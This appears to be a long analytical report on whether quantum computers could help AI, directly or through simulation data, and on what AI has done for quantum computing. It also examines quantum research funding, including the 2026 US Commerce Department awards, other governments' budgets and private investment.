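If AI stalls instead, quantum computers have more time to catch up, but extra time alone isn't enough. Training the example model would take 6 × 10¹⁸ times as many multiplications as Starling's 500,000. IBM's roadmap raises the number of operations tenfold between 2029 and 2033, and at that pace the machine would be big enough in about 2104. A slowdown in AI would make more difference to the indirect uses. If progress stops because developers run out of good data or need better materials for chips, a quantum computer that simulates molecules in the 2030s might help with either.

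## Can quantum computers help AI indirectly, and can AI bring them sooner?

A language model could use a quantum computer as a tool, as a person uses a calculator, even if the quantum computer were far too slow to train the model. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) argues that advanced AI systems will eventually do this. Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a stake in the idea. Their most general argument is that the laws of physics determine what any computer can do, so the best AI will end up using the most powerful operations that physics allows. This may well be right about what is possible, but a tool also has to be worth its price on problems that people want to solve, so each proposed use has to be assessed separately.

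### The uses that Spiropulu and Neven propose

| Proposed use | What a quantum computer would add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Answers in hours instead of trillions of years | Useful for breaking codes and little else |
| Optimisation | Better schedules, routes and designs | Large speedups known only for very specific problems |
| Games | Better choice of moves | Quadratic speedups take too long to pay off |
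| Coordination | Entangled partners can match their choices better | Needs a quantum network |
| Training neural networks | Far fewer steps per training run | Needs cheap, error-corrected QRAM |
| Links between data centres | Fewer qubits than bits for some questions | Needs a quantum network and a suitable question |
| Simulation | Training data about molecules and materials | Slow, with strong classical competition |
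| Sensing | Learning from quantum states before measurement | Suitable sensors don't exist yet |

Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge several of these obstacles. For optimisation, they point to decoded quantum interferometry, a recent method that appears to give a more than quadratic speedup on a polynomial-fitting problem. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a review from Google's AI and quantum teams, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) note that nobody yet knows what kind of problem suits this method.

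Spiropulu and Neven also find it plausible that an AI with a quantum computer would beat a purely classical one at chess or Go, because choosing a move is a form of optimisation. But a quadratic speedup wouldn't be enough at normal time limits. In Babbush and colleagues' generous example, a quantum computer with the newer, faster gates still needs 18 hours to catch up with 3,000 processor cores, and a chess player usually has a few minutes per move.

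Entanglement gives players a proven advantage in some cooperative games. In the best-known one, two players who can't communicate each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. Their replies must differ if both received a 1, and must match otherwise. Players who share entangled qubits can win about 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% for players who don't. AI systems can usually send each other messages, so this advantage matters only when they must act before a message could arrive, as in simultaneous trades on distant stock exchanges.

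The boldest proposal is to use a quantum computer to train certain neural networks in far fewer steps. For *n* training examples and *t* passes through them, Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a classical computer needs *t* × *n*² steps and a quantum computer needs *n* + *t* × log *n*. With a trillion examples and one pass, that is 10²⁴ steps for the classical computer and about 10¹² for the quantum one. The quantum figure assumes a QRAM that holds all the data, and they say it is an open question whether an error-corrected one can be built at a reasonable cost.

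They also suggest that quantum processes might produce consciousness, and cite unpublished data on xenon as an anaesthetic. Even if that were true, it wouldn't mean that a quantum computer makes AI better at any task. Simulation and sensing are the most promising uses on the list, because both involve inherently quantum mechanical problems.

### Learning from quantum data

A classical computer can read a photograph repeatedly, but it can get data about a quantum state only from measurements, which destroy most of the state's information. A quantum computer can store the state and process it before measuring it. This advantage comes from better access to information, so faster classical computers can't remove it.

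Huang, Broughton and colleagues demonstrated this on a Google processor in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021). A qubit can be measured in three basic ways, called X, Y and Z, and measuring it in one way destroys the information the other two would have given. The team prepared many copies of a state of up to 20 qubits with one hidden pattern. When every qubit in the pattern was measured in the right way, the product of the results almost always had the same sign, but a wrong choice for even one of them made the sign random. After all the measurements, the researchers named two patterns and asked which one was present.

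When the pattern involves all 20 qubits, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to choose the measurements. Cleverer methods need fewer attempts, but the team proved that anyone who measures one copy at a time needs on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million. A quantum computer can measure two copies together and check whether their X, Y and Z results each agree, without revealing the individual results. These comparisons don't disturb one another, so in the ideal case a fixed number of copies is enough, however many qubits there are.

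Even on noisy hardware, the two-copy method did far better than any one-copy method could in theory. With 10 or more qubits, the team's one-copy method didn't reach 70% accuracy even after 5,000 attempts. A small neural network interpreted the two-copy results, so quantum data was helping a classical AI model. But the data came from states the researchers had prepared inside the same processor, because they had no sensor that could deliver quantum states from outside.

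Storing quantum data only helps if the memory is good enough. In *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the quality needed for a similar hidden-pattern task, using nine pairs of qubits. They added noise that weakened the X and Y signals in the memory. When 88% of those signals survived, the memory gave a 21-fold advantage, but when 56% survived, it was worse than having no memory. Each added pair increased the advantage if more than about 64% of the signals survived, and reduced it if less did. A simple three-qubit error-correcting code could turn a shrinking advantage into a growing one, but only when the noise was mostly of one kind.

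Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, studied a task in which a machine must learn what to measure. Each quantum state has an amplitude for every string of bits, and a hidden function decides whether that amplitude is positive or negative. The machine must output two strings that differ in a particular set of positions, and whether their amplitudes have the same sign. A quantum computer can learn from labelled examples which positions matter, then make the two amplitudes interfere to get the answer. A method that measures every state in a fixed way beforehand must collect enough information to cover all the possibilities.

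With 30 to 40 noisy qubits, the rival would need months or years to match the quantum computer, even at a million measurements a second. A year of measurements at that rate would use about 3 × 10¹³ copies of the state. These estimates have not yet been tested on hardware. Danaci and colleagues extrapolated them from simulations of up to 22 qubits, and they describe the task itself as contrived.

### Generating data that a classical computer can't

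*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) came closer to today's generative AI, which learns from examples and produces new ones. The team chose the settings of a quantum circuit, used it to generate ordinary strings of bits as examples, and had a classical program work out the settings from those strings. They designed the task so that this last step would be easy. Producing new strings from the learned circuit takes a quantum computer once the circuit is large enough.

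The experiment used up to 68 qubits. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) and a decision-tree program learned from the same examples and did worse as the circuits grew. At these sizes, a better classical simulator might still have reproduced the strings. For the harder cases, the team inferred the performance from an earlier 67-qubit experiment and estimated that the quantum model would beat the Frontier supercomputer even if Frontier ran for about 18,000 years.

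The comparison favours the quantum model, because a quantum circuit produced the data and the model had the same form as that circuit. The strings have no use outside the test. Huang and colleagues say the search for practical data that suit such models still has to be done. Nobody has shown that text or images suit them.

These tasks matter little outside physics at present, but they could matter more if quantum sensors improve. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most of today's quantum sensors use single particles or large groups of independent ones, whereas the biggest learning advantages need states of many qubits. The state would also have to move from the sensor into the quantum computer undisturbed, and this step, called transduction, is still difficult.

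### Quantum simulations as training data

A more practical idea is to use a quantum computer to calculate properties of molecules, save the results as ordinary data, and train a classical AI model on them. Tomašev and colleagues suspect this will be the first way quantum computers help AI in the real world. The quantum computer could be slow, since the classical model would make all the later predictions.

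Chemists already use neural networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Most are trained on results from density functional theory, an approximate method that is fast but unreliable for some materials. Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) trained one of these networks further on just 26 energies from calculations that used a quantum computer in Osaka (*From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*).

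| Problem | New training energies | Before | After | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy barrier of a reaction inside a carbon tube (kcal/mol) | 3 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Energy of that reaction's product (kcal/mol) | 3 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 11.2 |
| Heat of water binding to a copper site in a porous material (kJ/mol) | 14 | −28.8 | −47.3 | −48.0 |

The other nine energies described carbon monoxide on a metal particle. After training on them, the model correctly predicted where the molecule prefers to sit. The water result is the most impressive, because training on just 14 energies improved an average over more than two million positions of the water molecule. The reaction result shows the risk of using so little data. The model trained on three energies from the same reaction outside the tube, and its prediction of the product's energy inside the tube became less accurate.

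However, the quantum computer wasn't needed for any of this. Its largest calculation placed four electrons in four orbitals, which allows only 36 arrangements if two electrons are spin-up and two are spin-down, and a laptop can handle that instantly. Classical programs then did the rest of the chemistry, and the reference values for the reaction also came from a classical calculation. The study is good evidence that a few accurate energies can improve a chemistry model, but classical computers can supply such energies too.

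Quantum computers would have to supply energies that classical computers can't, and classical methods keep improving. FeMoco, the metal cluster in nitrogen-fixing bacteria, has long been the standard example of a problem for quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated its energy on ordinary computers to within about 1 kcal/mol, using the same simplified model as most of the quantum estimates. They found that the main difficulty is choosing among many fairly simple states, including 35 patterns of electron spin. They ranked the candidates with quick methods and used slower, more accurate methods only on the best candidates.

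This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the answer relies on extrapolation. In one of their two methods, the lowest energy they calculated directly was still 8.8 kcal/mol above the final estimate. Real FeMoco is also more complicated than the model. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) concludes that a quantum advantage on FeMoco may be further away than people thought, because a realistic model would have to include more electrons and the surrounding protein.

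Simulating how quantum systems change over time is a stronger case, because it is generally hard for classical methods. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using quantum computers to interpret magnetic resonance measurements, which carry information about the distances between atoms. Google and its partners have tried this on small organic molecules. If it worked for proteins, it could provide new training data for models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and was trained on a database that took fifty years to assemble. Spiropulu and Neven also propose simulating the fuel in fusion reactors, where experiments last less than a billionth of a second.

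### From a molecule to a better chip

Better materials could eventually help AI more directly, for example through chips that waste less energy as heat or backup batteries for data centres. The table gives a rough timetable for one such material.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large enough quantum computer | Until about 2033 or later | IBM's Blue Jay, which would still run too few gates for the 2021 FeMoco estimate |
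| Calculate 14 energies | 2 to 8 weeks | 1 to 4 days each, as for FeMoco |
| Train a classical model and screen candidates | Days to weeks | Conventional chips |
| Make and test the best candidates | 1 to 3 years | Guess |
| Start mass production | 5 to 10 years | Guess |

On these figures, the material would reach data centres in about 2040 at the earliest. The quantum calculation is one of the shortest steps, so a faster quantum computer would hardly change the date. The quantum calculation also has to be a small part of the work, because simulating a material at room temperature can take millions or billions of energy calculations, and a million of them at one day each would take 2,700 years. Do and colleagues note that error correction will keep individual calculations slow even on future machines.

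Classical AI models already screen materials, and they will keep improving while quantum computers are being developed. A quantum computer would help only with materials that those models get wrong and that other classical methods can't calculate accurately either. Such materials probably exist, including some superconductors, but nobody knows whether a better AI chip depends on one.

### Compression without a quantum computer

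Quantum physics has already given AI developers one useful technique. Physicists invented tensor networks to describe systems of many particles without writing down every amplitude, and the same mathematics can shrink a neural network. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters contains about 16.8 million numbers. A tensor network might replace it with two smaller tables, linked by an index with 64 values, that contain 524,288 numbers in total, or 1/32 as many. The result is approximate, so developers usually train the smaller network a little more to recover some of the lost accuracy.

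The OECD blog post *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, which gives its authors' own views, says some research has cut memory use and computation by a factor of 10 to 100, often with modest losses of accuracy. The post includes no test of its own, and a result on one network may not carry over to another. At 16 bits per parameter, the hundred-billion-parameter example model takes up 200 gigabytes and needs three H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Even a tenfold saving in memory would let it fit on one.

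Developers can combine this technique with established ones, such as storing each parameter in fewer bits. But the technique makes the classical alternative cheaper, which slightly reduces the need for a quantum computer.

### Would quantum hardware save energy?

Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computers to help with AI's growing use of electricity. They estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, though a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 250 for the chips alone. Their main argument for a saving is that a quantum computer could hold vast amounts of training data in superposition, which again depends on QRAM.

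Doing the same arithmetic on a quantum computer would use far more energy. An Nvidia B200 uses a little under one trillionth of a joule for each 16-bit multiply-add. To match that efficiency, Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer would have to run on about 9 billionths of a watt. In a superconducting machine, the refrigerator alone uses thousands of watts. If the whole machine drew 10 kilowatts, its algorithm would have to take about a trillion times fewer operations than the classical one to use the same energy.

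Savings of that size are possible for factoring or some simulations, but no known algorithm offers them for training language models. According to the OECD post, nobody has demonstrated energy savings from quantum machine learning at scale, and experts don't expect widespread commercial use within a decade.

### What AI has done for quantum computing

AI has been more useful to quantum computing than the reverse. In *When AI meets quantum information*, Chen and colleagues call the relationship "asymmetric" because AI is becoming an essential tool for building and running quantum devices, while quantum methods for AI are still being explored.

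Decoding, or working out which qubits have gone wrong, suits neural networks because a simulator can produce unlimited training examples. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit made about 30% fewer errors than a leading fast decoder on data from a Google chip, and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow one. On Google's hardware, a 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to half a step up in code distance. The first version was too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine. Tomašev and colleagues report that the 2025 version, AlphaQubit 2, processes each round in under a microsecond and handles larger codes and types of code that were previously hard to decode. On Helios, GPUs have already decoded errors during a calculation.

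AI can also help with calibration, which means tuning the signals that control each qubit. The numbers that manufacturers supply can be unreliable. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues picked twelve groups of four qubits that looked good by those numbers, seven of the groups contained a faulty or badly tuned qubit. In 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google trained a program to adjust a processor's controls while it ran, using the error checks as feedback. This kept the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable when the researchers deliberately let the controls drift. Even small improvements in calibration matter, because logical errors fall faster than physical ones.

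Learning programs can also shorten quantum circuits. In 2025, Huang and colleagues used 40 qubits to find short circuits that reproduced long simulations of a physical system. They proved that no classical program can do this efficiently in general, unless classical computers can match quantum ones on every problem. However, they had designed the system in advance to have a short circuit. AI systems that design circuits on ordinary computers test each candidate by simulation, which becomes very slow as circuits grow.

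The largest recent gains from AI are in theory. AI systems proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum speedups. They also discovered the main result about quartic speedups in linear algebra, which confirms a quantum speedup. AI is speeding up research on quantum algorithms, but the results won't necessarily be more favourable to quantum computing.

### Could the two speed each other up?

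Tomašev and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle", in which better AI leads to better quantum computers, which in turn improve AI. The first half has begun. AI can speed up the design, tuning and programming of quantum hardware, and it might find error-correcting codes that need far fewer physical qubits. It can't do much to shorten the time it takes to make, cool and test chips. Even a perfect decoder has to wait for the hardware to finish each round of error checks.

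The second half of the loop is much weaker. More accurate energies for molecules would improve chemistry models, but general AI systems are the ones that write software, prove theorems and design decoders. To close the loop, a quantum computer would have to improve those systems, and the most plausible route is through better chips. If a new material doubled the computing power that developers could buy with the same money, the gain would equal about five months of growth in computing power at a fivefold annual rate, and it would arrive around 2040.

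An AI system could try to strengthen this link by searching for a quantum algorithm that solves a problem AI developers have. Tomašev and colleagues call the shortage of concrete applications an "existential risk" for quantum computing, and suggest that AI could help because the search requires knowledge of quantum algorithms and many other fields. A single discovery could change the outlook, and it could come long before the hardware needed to run the algorithm. But the same AI systems can also look for faster classical methods, which anyone can use immediately on chips they already own.

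## Who pays for quantum computing, and how much?

Governments pay for much of the research on quantum computing, investors finance most of the start-ups, and a few large technology companies run their own laboratories. The totals are easy to overstate because reports often add up money at different stages of funding, and the same dollar can appear in the news at each stage. In the United States, Congress first authorises a programme, which usually sets a ceiling on its budget. Congress then has to appropriate the money before an agency can spend it. The agency announces whom it plans to fund, signs contracts, and pays out the money over several years.

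### The American awards of 2026

The largest recent funding package came from the US Commerce Department, which signed letters of intent with nine companies on 21 May 2026 for a total of $2.013 billion. The letters set out plans and don't bind either side. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026), published by NIST, the department's standards agency, describes the engineering problem each company is supposed to work on.

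| Company | Amount, up to | Problem to solve | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $1 billion | Making wafers for superconducting qubits at production scale | 16 September |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A secure factory for five different types of quantum chip | 8 September |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Controlling tens of thousands of neutral atoms | 13 November |
| D-Wave | $100 million | Better insulating materials and denser packaging, for more qubits with fewer errors | 8 September |
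| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Losing less light, and detecting single photons at higher temperatures | 8 September |
| Quantinuum | $100 million | Reliable, low-loss optical parts for trapped ions | 8 September |
| Rigetti | $100 million | Smaller readout electronics and new refrigerator designs | 8 September |
| Infleqtion | $100 million | Powerful optics, readout and error correction for neutral atoms | Letter of intent |
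| Diraq | $38 million | Large, reliable arrays of silicon qubits | Letter of intent |

The five CHIPS quantum awards signed on 8 September total $775 million (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). Adding the awards to IBM and Atom Computing (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*) brings the finalized total to as much as $1.875 billion. The other $138 million, for Infleqtion and Diraq, still appears to be at the letter-of-intent stage.

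About 68% of the package goes to two foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies to sell or use. One is Anderon, a new IBM subsidiary in Albany, New York. IBM is adding $1 billion of its own and reports that the factory is already processing the first quantum wafers, the discs from which chips are cut (IBM, 2026). Nordqvist (2026), in *IBM-backed Anderon finalizes up to $1B US quantum foundry award*, cautions that a working machine also needs packaging, control electronics, cooling and software. Anderon has not disclosed its future customers, manufacturing yields or a date for commercial production.

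The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $11 billion for semiconductor research alongside much larger subsidies for chip factories. Congress approved this research budget four years before the announcement, and the department later chose to spend part of it on quantum hardware. Adding the 2026 awards to the 2022 research budget therefore counts the same money twice.

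NIST's announcement lists national defence, new materials and medicines, financial modelling, and energy systems as expected benefits, but not AI. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Admin to Invest $2 Billion in Quantum Computing Firms* says quantum computing combined with AI could greatly speed up scientific research, though this is the news site's background and not the department's stated reason for the awards.

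### What the government gets in return

The US Commerce Department takes a non-controlling minority stake in every company it funds. The government had already converted Intel's chip subsidies into shares in 2025, and the Pentagon has a stake in the mining company MP Materials. Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards* treats both as precedents.

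In May, the only government stake with a published size was 1% of GlobalFoundries. Company filings in September provided more details. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, while about half of the cash depends on reaching milestones. These awards work more like share sales than grants. If one of the companies missed every milestone, the government would have paid roughly $50 million for shares worth $100 million at signing, unless the contract requires it to return some of them.

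The milestones also make the amount awarded a maximum, and a company could receive much less. A senior Commerce official quoted by The Fiscal Times said the department was making many investments to spread the risk, and conceded that any payoff could take many years.

### Other American programmes

In September 2026 the Energy Department opened a competition for American companies to build the first fault-tolerant quantum computer that is useful for science. It plans to pay a total of up to $215 million to firms that reach certain milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). In October the department announced a further effort on fault-tolerant machines as part of a larger package (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). That package also includes $159 million for the Genesis Mission (the department's programme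 for using AI in science) and $96 million for early-career researchers, but neither sum is a quantum budget.

In November 2025 the department announced $625 million over five years for its five quantum research centres. Only $125 million came from that year's budget, and the rest depends on what Congress appropriates later. DARPA, which is checking IBM's plans, can also pay up to about $300 million in the last stage of its benchmarking programme to each company that passes the earlier stages.

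President Trump signed an executive order on quantum technology, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, on 22 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to coordinate their work, but only Congress can appropriate money for it. In July, Senators Mike Rounds and Richard Blumenthal introduced the National Quantum Readiness Act to write two parts of the order into law. Their press release, which the political blog South Dakota War College reposted as *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Bolster National Security and Innovation through Quantum Technologies* (2026), shows that the bill mostly concerns sensors, networks and supply chains. The bill would require the Pentagon to pick at least three sensor projects within 60 days. Agencies would also consider prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

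The main US law on civilian quantum research is the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which authorised about $1.2 billion over five years. Those authorisations ran out in September 2023, but research continued because Congress kept appropriating money for the agencies involved. Federal spending on quantum research of all kinds has been around $1 billion a year. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in January 2026 to extend the initiative to 2034.

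Scott (2026) reports in *Congress Moves To Boost Quantum Funding By 68%* that bipartisan support was building by August for a large increase in funding, so the increase was still a proposal. The headline also lists four companies' stock symbols, which suggests that the article was written with investors in mind, and the 68% is best checked against the text of a bill.

### Other governments

Totals from other countries are hard to compare because they cover different periods and activities. Some are past spending and others are promises for the next decade.

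| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No official total; often put at $10–15 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU and its member states | Over €11 billion | Five years to 2025 | Public funding for all quantum technology |
| Germany | About €3 billion | 2023–2026 | A national plan, which overlaps with the EU total |
| United Kingdom | £2.5 billion | 2024–2034 | A ten-year plan for all quantum technology |
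| Japan | ¥1.05 trillion (about $7 billion) | Announced in late 2024 | Next-generation chips as well as quantum computing |
| India | ₹60 billion (about $730 million) | 2023–2031 | A national mission for all quantum technology |
| Australia | A$940 million (about $620 million) | From 2024 | Shares, grants and loans for one company, PsiQuantum |

The European total averages about €2.2 billion a year over the five years, roughly twice the usual federal spending in the United States. But the European figure combines the budgets of many countries, which often fund similar projects, and American companies attract far more private money.

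Some international tallies of quantum funding are inflated because they count all of the ¥1.05 trillion that Japan's government set aside for advanced chips and quantum computing together. If quantum computing got a tenth of that money, Japan's contribution would be about $700 million, close to India's.

Companies receive money from Britain's plan in much smaller amounts. Infleqtion (2026) announced in December that Innovate UK, a government funding agency, had awarded it £14 million to build a machine with 1,000 physical qubits. The contract is the first phase of a British procurement programme called ProQure. Because it pays for a specific machine, it is easier to judge than a ten-year total.

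The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The $10 billion in Scott's headline resembles a number that has circulated since 2017, when newspapers reported plans for a national quantum laboratory in Hefei. The consultancy McKinsey later published an estimate of about $15 billion, which many reports repeat as if it were an official budget. Neither comes with a list of projects and yearly payments that outsiders could check. If $15 billion covers five years, China spends $3 billion a year, but if $10 billion covers ten, it spends $1 billion.

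The true figure could be higher than either, since provinces and state-owned companies also pay for research, or lower, since local governments don't always deliver the money they promise. In 2025 China announced a state-backed venture fund that aims to raise about 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, over 20 years. The fund is meant to support several fields, including quantum technology, AI and hydrogen energy, so its size doesn't show how much will go to quantum. A dollar also pays for more research in China than in California because salaries are lower. China is probably one of the largest public funders, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it outspends the United States, or by how much.

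### Investors and large companies

Several companies in the May package rely much more on private money than on the government's. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion from investors in 2025, and Quantinuum raised about $600 million. Infleqtion reported more than $550 million in new funding when it went public. These sums total at least $2.15 billion, about seven times the $300 million the Commerce Department planned for the three companies.

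The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* seems to exaggerate in calling the awards "closer to a survival event" for Infleqtion, D-Wave and Rigetti. Infleqtion had its $550 million, and D-Wave had more than $800 million in cash in autumn 2025, mostly from selling shares while their price was high. A $100 million award helps companies with this much money, and official approval may reassure their investors, but they could survive for some time without the award.

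McKinsey estimated that quantum start-ups raised about $2 billion in 2024. The trade publication The Quantum Insider counted $3.8 billion raised in the first nine months of 2025. Listed companies also raised large sums, including $2 billion in a single share sale by IonQ in October 2025. Companies may keep this money in the bank for years or use it to buy other companies, so these totals are a poor guide to research spending. Share prices are an even poorer guide. Shares in the listed recipients rose by 7% to 21% before the market opened on the day of the May announcement, but a higher price brings a company no cash unless it sells more shares.

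Funding from the stock market can also disappear quickly. A fall in share prices can leave a company that has little revenue and expects to lose money for years unable to raise money by selling shares, whereas a ten-year government programme is hard to cancel in a week.

The big technology companies are harder to assess because their accounts don't show quantum research separately. IBM has given the most information. In 2025 it announced plans to spend more than $30 billion over five years on American research and manufacturing for mainframes and quantum computers, but didn't say how it would divide the money. Its $1 billion for Anderon is the clearest commitment to quantum hardware alone.

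Google, Microsoft and Amazon all design their own quantum chips and haven't published what this costs them. As a rough estimate, a laboratory with 500 employees, at an average of $500,000 each including equipment, would cost $250 million a year. Even $1 billion a year would be a small expense for any of these companies. They can afford to continue for decades without a profit, but they can also stop without having to justify the decision to Congress, as a government program might.

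### The same money in AI

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $1.27 billion a day, in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. The entire May package equals about 38 hours of Nvidia's sales, and the Energy Department's competition equals about four. If governments, investors and companies worldwide put $20 billion a year into quantum technology, which is a guess and may well be too high, that would equal about 16 days of Nvidia's sales.

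The comparison is somewhat unfair, because customers buy Nvidia's chips to use them now, while the Commerce Department is paying for research. A better match is Nvidia's research budget, which was $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025. The May package would have covered about eight weeks of it.

Leaving aside the cost of buildings, networking and electricity, the $2.013 billion package would buy about 58,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at $35,000 each. That price is the middle of the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in 2024 for chips of that generation. Together the chips would match the arithmetic speed of about 131,000 H100s and could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. But they would add only as much computing power as 6.5% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Diverting the money to AI would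 hardly change the supply of compute, so AI developers lose very little from government funding of quantum computing.

### How much goes to machine learning?

None of the nine awards is for machine learning. TechSpot's *The US government is betting $300 million* (2026) describes the awards it covers as practical engineering work, with companies building and manufacturing components instead of writing quantum software. The US government's annual reports on quantum research don't list spending on machine learning separately. They divide spending into sensing, computing, networking, fundamental science and supporting technology, and machine learning could come under more than one of these.

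Any estimate of how much quantum funding goes to machine learning has to rely on assumptions. If half of all quantum funding goes to computing, a tenth of that to algorithms and software, and a fifth of that to machine learning, then machine learning gets 1% of the total. On $20 billion a year, that is $200 million, or less than four hours of Nvidia's sales. All three fractions are guesses, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Machine learning's share would still be small, because most of the money goes to hardware.

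The same quantum computer can run both chemistry programs and learning algorithms, so funding for better qubits supports both, and AI could get more than 1% of the benefit. However, the low share does show that very few people are paid to find out whether quantum computers have a use in AI, even though any such use depends on algorithms nobody has found yet.

The Commerce Department has also funded AI directly. The office behind the quantum awards agreed to give $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that began inside Google's parent, Alphabet, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*. That is five times the award to Quantinuum. The "AQ" stands for AI and quantum, but the award is for using AI to discover semiconductor materials, and the company's models run on conventional chips, so the work doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

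## Would more research funding bring results for AI sooner?

More money would probably bring useful quantum computers somewhat sooner. It would do much less to produce an algorithm that gives AI developers a reason to use one, and without that algorithm, the hardware would make little difference to AI. Progress at funded laboratories is a benefit of the extra money only if it would otherwise have come later, and companies that have already raised billions from investors might have done much of the same work anyway.

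### Obstacles that money can shorten

GeekWire reported from a conference in 2019 that Jacob Taylor, then a White House adviser on quantum science, said building a quantum computer brought to mind materials science, control electronics, cryogenics, lasers and vacuum systems. He didn't list qubits. The American awards of 2026 target much the same problems. NIST also mentions manufacturing variation between devices and the connections between chips.

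| Obstacle | Evidence that money helps | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | IBM reported in 2025 that moving to a larger factory had at least halved the time needed to build each processor | Making and testing each batch |
| Cooling | Manufacturers build refrigerators to order, and IBM built an unusually large one itself in 2022 | Cooling and warming each test chip; helium-3, a gas the refrigerators need, is scarce |
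| Control electronics and lasers | Mostly indirect: companies now order parts that research groups used to build by hand | Designing parts for machines much larger than any so far |
| Trained staff | Rises in public research budgets have led to more doctorates and more researchers | Two years for a master's degree, five or more for a doctorate |
| An algorithm for a valuable AI task | None so far | Unknown |

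More funding can speed up the development of quantum chips, but only up to a point. Suppose a company needs eight rounds of designing, making and testing a chip, at six months each. A factory that halves the time per round would cut the total from four years to two. Ten such factories wouldn't cut it to a few months, because each design depends on the test results from the previous one.

Training could be one of the cheaper things to fund. According to the University of Washington, the physicist Charles Marcus told a panel that the region's companies need only a few people with doctorates but many with master's degrees. Students who start a master's course in 2027 could be at work in 2029.

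### Obstacles that wait on ideas

Nobody knows what purchase or experiment would produce a useful quantum algorithm for AI. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's quantum group, divides the path to an application into five stages. Researchers invent an algorithm, find specific problems on which it beats classical methods, connect those problems to a real use, work out how many qubits and gates it needs, and put it to work. The paper argues that the second and third stages get too few resources.

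The second stage is difficult because a proof that classical computers struggle in the worst case doesn't show how to construct such a case, and randomly chosen cases are often easy. The paper lists only 15 problems with a large supply of hard cases and a better than quadratic speedup. None of them is training a neural network, but three resemble machine learning: finding a signal in a noisy table of numbers, finding groups in a network, and learning a hidden rule from noisy bits. All three have quartic speedups.

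Getting from the first stage to the third can take a long time. Harrow and colleagues' 2008 paper on linear equations has more than 4,000 citations, but Babbush and colleagues know of no promising real-world use for its algorithm with a better than quadratic speedup. The field grew enormously in the 17 years after the paper, so general funding alone wasn't enough to produce such a use.

Perhaps too little of the money went to finding useful algorithms. The Google team observes that the share of researchers working on certain basic questions about algorithms seems to have fallen, and partly blames universities and companies for rewarding safe work. Finding a use for an existing algorithm also earns less prestige than inventing a new one. To counter this, Google sponsors a $5 million prize for applications, equal to about 0.25% of the Commerce Department's May package. Google has an interest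 in the argument because it would profit from uses that other people found, but the argument is still plausible. Nobody has measured whether doubling the number of algorithm researchers would double the number of useful algorithms found.

Hardware funding might help with ideas too. According to the paper, people learned how good neural networks and several other classical methods were mainly by running them at scale, because theory was a poor guide. Some quantum methods may also need to be tested this way, which can't happen until large machines exist.

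### Who paid for the decisive steps?

Companies paid for some of the most important early ideas. Peter Shor was at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when he found the factoring method in 1994 and the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995. Lov Grover also worked at Bell Labs, though AT&T had no quantum computer to sell. Andrew Steane independently found another code at the University of Oxford at about the same time as Shor, so quantum error correction would probably have arrived within a year or so even without AT&T's money.

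Public money did more in the next step, the proof that error correction works at any scale if the components are good enough. Teams at several institutions proved versions of this in the late 1990s, including one at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory. One member of the Los Alamos team, Wojciech Zurek, had come to the subject from basic physics. He wanted to know why nobody ever finds Schrödinger's cat both dead and alive, according to *The Race to Build a Quantum Computer* (Dickman, 2026). A funder looking for computing applications could easily have declined to fund that question.

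Harrow and two colleagues acknowledged support for their algorithm from the W. M. Keck Foundation, an American charity, and a publicly funded British research council. The work needed no quantum hardware.

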